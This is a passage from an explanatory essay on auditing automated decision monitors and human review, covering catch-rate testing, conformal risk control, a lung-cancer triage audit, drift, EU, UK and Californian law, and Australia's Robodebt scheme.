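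Planted errors can measure the monitor's catch rate as well as keep reviewers alert. If the agency adds 200 harmful cases and the monitor flags 170, the catch rate is 85%, with a plausible range of about 79% to 90%. If 1% of decisions are harmful, finding 200 natural cases would mean checking about 20,000 decisions. The agency can also test the monitor and reviewer together by recording whether the reviewer stops the planted cases that the monitor flags. It must remove all planted cases before they take effect.

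Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a related test that makes variants of real errors, for example by rewording them, and measures how often the monitor misses a variant. They caution that the guarantee covers only the chosen method of making variants. Planted cases have the same limit. The original errors also have to be a representative sample of all errors. If they all come from cases the monitor once flagged, the test will underestimate how often the monitor misses errors.

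### Which cases to send to a person

The agency also has to choose which decisions the monitor can make on its own. Selective prediction means letting a model decide when it is confident and abstain when it isn't. It works best when the model's confidence is calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines this as being right as often as the stated confidence implies, so 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct.

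With calibrated probabilities, the costs of error determine the threshold. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses this rule when no person is available:

block if P(harmful) > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a miss costs €900 and a false alarm costs €100 (the figures are again invented). If *p* is the chance that a case is harmful, clearing it costs €900 × *p* on average and blocking it costs €100 × (1 − *p*), so the monitor should block any case where *p* is above 10%. If a person can review a case for €20 and is always right, review is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 2% and 80%.

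Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person performs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated the prediction and the choice of who makes it as one problem. A deferral system learns from past cases where people do better than the model, and sends them those cases. If the €20 reviewer misses 20% of harmful cases, her review costs €20 + €180 × *p*, including the expected cost of her mistakes. Her review is then worthwhile only when *p* is between about 3% and 29%. Above that range, blocking the case automatically costs less than having her review it.

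These savings can be modest. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tests AI agents for business use, rules based on the model's confidence still sent an average of 53% of cases to people.

No rule based on the monitor's score can catch a confident wrong answer. If the monitor gives a harmful decision a 0.5% chance of harm, it clears that decision along with the harmless ones that have the same score. This can happen even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated. Among 10,000 decisions with that score, about 50 should be harmful, but the score can't be used to tell which ones.

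The monitor's confidence cannot replace an audit either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that nobody can check whether a model's confidence is justified on the kinds of cases that never receive a label.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a monitor's threshold so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced it as an extension of conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs. To limit the miss rate to 10%, an agency could proceed as follows:

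1. It collects *n* harmful cases that it did not use to build the monitor. These are the calibration cases.
2. It runs the monitor on them and records the scores.
3. It lowers the threshold for a flag until this condition holds:

(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

The added 1 counts the next harmful case as a miss, which provides a margin for small samples. The agency can accept up to nine misses with 99 calibration cases, but none with nine cases. With eight cases, even zero misses gives 1 ÷ 9, or 11%, so the monitor has to flag everything.

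The method needs no assumptions about how the monitor works. A poor monitor can still meet the limit, but it will flag so many cases that it saves little work. The method does require an error measure that never rises as the monitor flags more cases. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of cleared cases that are wrong does not, because it can rise if the extra flags remove mostly correct cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to measures that can rise in this way.

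*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration cases an agency might have drawn and the next case. An unlucky set of calibration cases can therefore produce a threshold that misses more than 10%. *CHOIR* (2026), which applied risk control to predictions of injury in road crashes, exceeded its limits at a few settings, by at most 4.8% of the limit. A monitor that catches nearly all the common errors can also meet the limit while missing every example of a rare one.

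The main assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new ones together would not change their joint probability. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption. Missing labels can violate it from the start. If the agency calibrated its monitor on the 600 harmful decisions that people caught before automation, it would leave out the 400 they missed, and the guarantee would cover only the kinds of harm that people notice.

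### Conformal triage of lung-cancer patients

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what such guarantees mean for the patients whom software clears. They used records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. A model trained on other patients predicted who would die. For each patient, conformal prediction produced the set of outcomes it could not rule out. If the set contained only survival, the software released the patient without review. It sent everyone else to a person for review.

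The researchers set the method to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. Deaths were less common among these patients than among those the model had learned from, so the researchers also adjusted its predictions to the lower rate. The results are averages over 200 random splits of the patients into adjustment, calibration and test groups.

| Rule | Patients sent to a person | Share of patients who died whom the software released |
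|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, adjusted predictions | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivals | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The adjustment cut the reviewers' work by more than half and barely changed the share of sets that included the true outcome, which fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the software released 39% of the patients who went on to die. A hospital that tracked only the first two figures would have considered the change a success. The method's guarantee still held, because it covered all patients together. Most patients survived, so most of the permitted errors could fall on the minority who died.

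Separate thresholds avoided this mainly by sending almost everyone to human review. The threshold for deaths can't allow a release unless at least nine calibration patients died, for the same arithmetical reason as in the agency's case, and a typical calibration group of 31 included only seven deaths. A method designed to directly control risk sent every patient to review. With a second model, which used features from scans, the software released about 41% of the patients who died, with or without the adjustment.

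The study is small and uses old records, so its percentages should not be applied to other hospitals. But it shows how to measure the share of harmful cases that software clears without review, which any organisation could report. The guarantee an organisation buys should be about that share and be backed by enough known harmful cases.

### Delayed outcomes and drift

Some labels eventually arrive without an audit, such as when a refused claimant wins an appeal, a software change causes an incident, or a borrower defaults. An organisation should trace each of these back to the monitor's decision, but they are also a selective sample, since claimants who give up never appeal.

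Late labels also describe an earlier period. Li and colleagues needed to know who had survived for two years, so a hospital using their method would be calibrating on patients from at least two years before. The patients, the treatments or the software may have changed since then. This change is called drift, and it can invalidate an audit that was sound at the time.

Drift may barely change the number of flags. Suppose 500 of the agency's acceptable decisions become harmful in a new way, and the monitor catches only 20% of these. Total flags rise from 2,830 to 2,920, a 3% increase that a manager could easily attribute to chance, but the number of harmful decisions the monitor clears rises from 150 to 550.

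A repeated audit would have a good chance of revealing this. A random sample of 1,000 cleared decisions would contain between five and six harmful ones on average, up from one or two. If the agency restored wider human review whenever an audit found four or more harmful decisions, it would respond to the change about 82% of the time and respond needlessly to about 7% of audits in normal periods. These figures assume that auditors catch every harmful decision in the sample. This rule is the kind of circuit breaker the Claude Code team wants.

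A team also needs a new audit when it updates its monitor. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that once a team has used the errors from an audit to improve its monitor, it cannot use the same cases to certify the new version, which may have learned to catch little beyond those errors. A company that changes its monitor every month needs fresh labels each time, or an audit plan designed in advance for repeated changes.

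## Law and responsibility in high-stakes decisions

If an agency's audits show that its automated monitor catches harmful decisions as well as its staff did, the monitor can take over that task. But someone must still authorise each decision, answer for it, hear objections and reverse it if it is wrong.

Software can do parts of these jobs, such as rescoring an application once someone has corrected the income figure. But an automated monitor cannot pay compensation, and it can factor in an applicant's months in hospital only if someone anticipated that kind of circumstance. Lawmakers disagree about which of these jobs a person must do, and at what stage.

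### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

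In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

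If the credit agency's score had not counted as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the loan applicant, OQ, would have had no one to ask for an explanation. The agency would not have owed her one, because legally it would not have made the decision, and the bank generally would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the EU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

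Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. A bank whose officers often departed from the score could argue that its case was different. Still, the reasoning creates a difficulty for any organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything. The EDPS, in guidance that it says is not a legal interpretation, recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

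An automated monitor, however accurate, cannot turn an automated decision into a human one, because it only adds more automated processing. But Article 22 of the GDPR does not require a person to read every refusal. Where an exception applies, a bank can let software decide, have a monitor check the results, and provide a person when an applicant asks for one. The monitor may also help the bank meet its duty to minimise errors.

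A loan applicant's hospital stay is health information, which belongs to a special category under the GDPR. A solely automated decision can use such information only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. A bank that added a field for hospital stays so that its software could allow for them would therefore face stricter rules than one that left them for an officer to consider on appeal.

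The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality. Governments seem to have resisted, as an early compromise text dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

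On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position agreed by the governments. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. The position is not yet law. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations were to start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

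### What an explanation must contain

In a second case, a phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

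In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

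The bank in the loan example could probably meet that standard by telling the applicant that she would have qualified if her repayments had been €200 lower. That explanation would not reveal that her income figure was a year old. The Court dealt with this problem separately, under the general right of access, which lets people check whether their data are correct. She could therefore ask for the recorded income as well as the explanation.

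The words "actually applied" also make the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter, so a plausible paragraph from a language model would not be enough by itself. Software can generate the explanation if someone has established that the explanation is faithful. A monitor that only reports that a decision passed its checks does not explain how the decision was made.

Companies cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

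### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

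Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, so an overseer can be what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate. Automated monitors can alert the overseer to unusual cases, but an organisation that relied on monitors alone would not comply. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a monitor cannot be one of the two. There are some exceptions to this requirement for policing and border control.

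For many high-risk systems, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets affected people demand a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the decision with the AI's help. The organisation using the system could have software draft the explanation, but it would have to know what part the system actually played, including whether the person making the decisions ever departed from its advice.

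Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people will probably find it hard to use before the rules defining those systems apply.

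### Britain and California

Britain has moved towards automation with a right to human review afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the UK version of Article 22. Organisations no longer need to meet one of that article's three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions, although tighter limits remain for special categories of data, such as health data. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention.

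British law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. A bank officer who signs every refusal without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement, and neither should an automated monitor. A bank can use a monitor in place of officers for the first decision, but it needs to involve a person if the applicant objects. Ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so the standard could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

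California, by contrast, has passed a law requiring human oversight when employers use AI in dismissals and workplace discipline. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the bill, SB 947, as the first of its kind in the United States. The governor signed it on 30 September, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, and it applies from July 2027.

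*SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee written notice that a person reviewed the decision, with a contact's name and information about the right to a description of the data used.

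PYMNTS reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. An automated monitor cannot supply this corroboration, and it would probably count as another automated decision system under the law's broad definition. But the human check may be weak, because the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the system's output.

Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner loses its connection and records her as idle for three hours, and software recommends dismissing her. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner log will find that they agree, and could approve it without asking her what happened. The law allows witness interviews as evidence but does not require them.

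Employers have to prove compliance once someone shows that they used an automated system. But enforcement is up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, since legislators removed an earlier provision that let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can order other relief.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when an agency automates a faulty rule and makes the people affected responsible for correcting its errors. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023.

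Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year or for a longer period of employment. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. This method works for people with steady earnings but fails for casual workers, students and anyone who was employed for only part of the year.

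In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits from January to June. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
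| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | Not claimed | A$50 |

The system would calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and would claim back A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

Officials had matched tax records with benefit records for years, and sometimes used averages. But compliance officers usually investigated a discrepancy first, and could ask an employer for payroll records. Staff began applying averages more widely by hand in 2015, and an online system took over much of the work in 2016. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system could start examining about that many in a week.

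Recipients now had to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, although the agency had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some never received the letters because the department had an old address. If a person didn't respond, the system could calculate a debt from the average without an officer checking it. The department then recovered the money by reducing benefits, taking tax refunds or using private debt collectors.

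When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging this way was unlawful. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless gave ministers the impression that the law did not need to change. Complaints became a national story around the start of 2017. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the scheme was treating people wrongly, but they did not stop it.

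In 2017, tribunal members also began to rule against debts based on averages. An appeal would have brought the issue before a court, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. In November 2019, in a case Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a recipient named Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was not valid. It announced refunds in 2020. People had pointed out the error early, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted.

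### Whether a monitor could have caught it

A monitor built on the same rule would have approved the woman's debt. It would have divided A$26,000 by 26, found the same A$1,000 and confirmed that she had reported less. Additional monitors would have missed every error of this kind if they all used the average as evidence of fortnightly income, and the department's records would have shown almost perfect agreement.

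Human reviewers with the same instructions would have done no better, as the staff who applied averages by hand in 2015 showed. To do better, reviewers would have needed either different evidence or permission to question the rule.

An automated monitor could have blocked every debt that lacked payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question. An AI reviewer with the text of the social security law might have noticed, as the department's lawyers did, that entitlement depended on fortnightly income. Checking a random sample of 20 debts against payslips would also have worked. Even if only a fifth of all the debts had been wrong, the sample would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

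But the lawyers' warning did not stop the scheme, and a warning from software would probably have been easier to ignore. A monitor could have prevented the harm only if officials could not switch it off or overrule it without justifying themselves to somebody outside the department. Green's requirement that an agency publicly justify an algorithm before using it is meant to address this problem.

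### Whether a person is owed a human decision

Defenders of human review argue that some people are owed a human judge even if software would make fewer mistakes. A human judge can respond to reasons nobody anticipated, and has to justify the decision as their own. On this view, an automated refusal treats the applicant as only a member of a statistical group, even if the prediction is right.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds no general justification for such a right. He considers arguments from accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons and wider social effects, and concludes that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually address people's concerns better. Human officials can also treat people as members of groups, and they may not explain themselves honestly.

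The right to a human decision can also leave other applicants worse off. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 people who qualify for a benefit, while an automated process wrongly refuses 20. If the agency keeps the officers, 30 more people in every 1,000 lose money they are entitled to. Most of them would probably prefer the more accurate process, especially if they could appeal to someone with the time and power to help.

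This reply is strong when the criteria are settled and someone can eventually tell which decisions were wrong. It is weaker when the decision calls for judgment, such as whether to excuse payments missed during a hospital stay, because there may be no right answer to calculate an error rate from. The bank could write a rule for hospital stays, but the next applicant may have missed payments while caring for a dying parent.

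The case for automated decisions with a human appeal also depends on a person hearing the appeal. If another model decides it on the same file, the applicant has had two automated decisions and no hearing. Supporters of this arrangement therefore accept that some people are owed a human decision, but they disagree with defenders of prior review about whether everyone must have one before the first decision takes effect.

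### Blame without control

Keeping a person in the process can make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose an officer has to sign 400 automated refusals in a seven-hour day, which leaves her 63 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. She cannot see how the model works, and her manager asks for a written reason whenever she overrides it. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, she is on record as having approved it, even though she had little chance to catch the error.

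The officer is a "liability sponge", or what Elish also calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She formally made the decision, but other people set her workload, chose the model and determined what she could see. The EDPS similarly warns organisations not to use human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

The objection applies to some of the new legal duties. A Californian employer will have to tell a dismissed worker that a person corroborated the decision. That notice could be accurate even if the person only checked that two copies of the same data matched. The SCHUFA ruling is a partial defence against this, because the Court considered how much the score influenced lenders in practice, not just who formally made the decision.

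Removing the officer who reviews a decision does not by itself settle who is responsible for it. A bank could blame the software's supplier, who could blame the bank's data. The GDPR gives a clearer answer. It makes the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the data, responsible for complying with its principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. An organisation can also hold a named executive responsible for the choice of system, its error rate and the conditions under which staff review its output, since the executive can change all three.

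An individual reviewer should answer for a decision only to the extent that she controlled it. Evidence of her control would include the time she had per case, the information on her screen, how often she and her colleagues overrode the system, and what happened to them when they did. If nobody overrides the system, the organisation should have to show that this is because the system is good.

### Review of every decision or review on appeal

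Human review on appeal costs much less than review of every decision, and the reviewer hears from someone with a reason to point out the error. An applicant who says "that is last year's salary" gives the reviewer information that could not have been found in the file. But an appeal helps only people who know that a decision was wrong, believe they can change it and have the means to try.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 500 people (all figures are invented). An officer who reads every refusal catches 60% of these mistakes, while an officer who hears appeals corrects 90% of those that reach her.

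| Arrangement | Wrong refusals at first | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reads every refusal | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Appeal only, 20% of those wrongly refused appeal | 500 | 90 | 410 |
| More accurate software, 20% appeal | 250 | 45 | 205 |
| More accurate software, 60% appeal | 250 | 135 | 115 |

If the number of initial mistakes stayed the same, two-thirds of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal for the cheaper arrangement to do as well as prior review. If better software halves the mistakes, the result is almost as good as prior review when only a fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal. An organisation that wants to replace its reviewers therefore has to know its appeal rate as well as its monitor's miss rate.

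The totals also do not show how the remaining errors are distributed. Suppose the 500 people in the second row consist of 250 who are used to dealing with officials and 250 who are ill, have little education or speak the language poorly. If 36% of the first group and 4% of the second appeal, the overall appeal rate is still 20%, but 169 people in the first group and 241 in the second remain wrongly refused. A reviewer who read every refusal with equal care would leave 100 people wrongly refused in each group.

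Robodebt is evidence that people may not appeal even when they have a good case. Hundreds of thousands paid money that the government had no right to claim. Some assumed its calculation was right, while others no longer had their payslips or could not face the process. Those who won at the tribunal had their debts corrected, but the government kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

Appeals can also take too long to help, and few people would pursue a small dispute for years. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited until December 2023 for the Court's ruling, by which time SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score. In CK's case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, an Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court ruled in 2025.

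An agency can make appeals work better by continuing payments until it decides the appeal, obtaining payslips itself and accepting objections by phone. It can also treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a faulty rule and look for other people the rule affected. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions provide a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules.

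The case for human review before a decision is stronger when waiting for an appeal would do serious harm, as when an agency stops someone's only income or a court considers detention. The case is weaker for approvals, since few applicants would contest a loan they received, although lending to someone who cannot repay also does harm. A bank could let software approve clear cases and have officers review proposed refusals. If it cannot afford that, it can at least telephone a sample of the people who were refused and did not appeal, and ask whether the facts on file are right.
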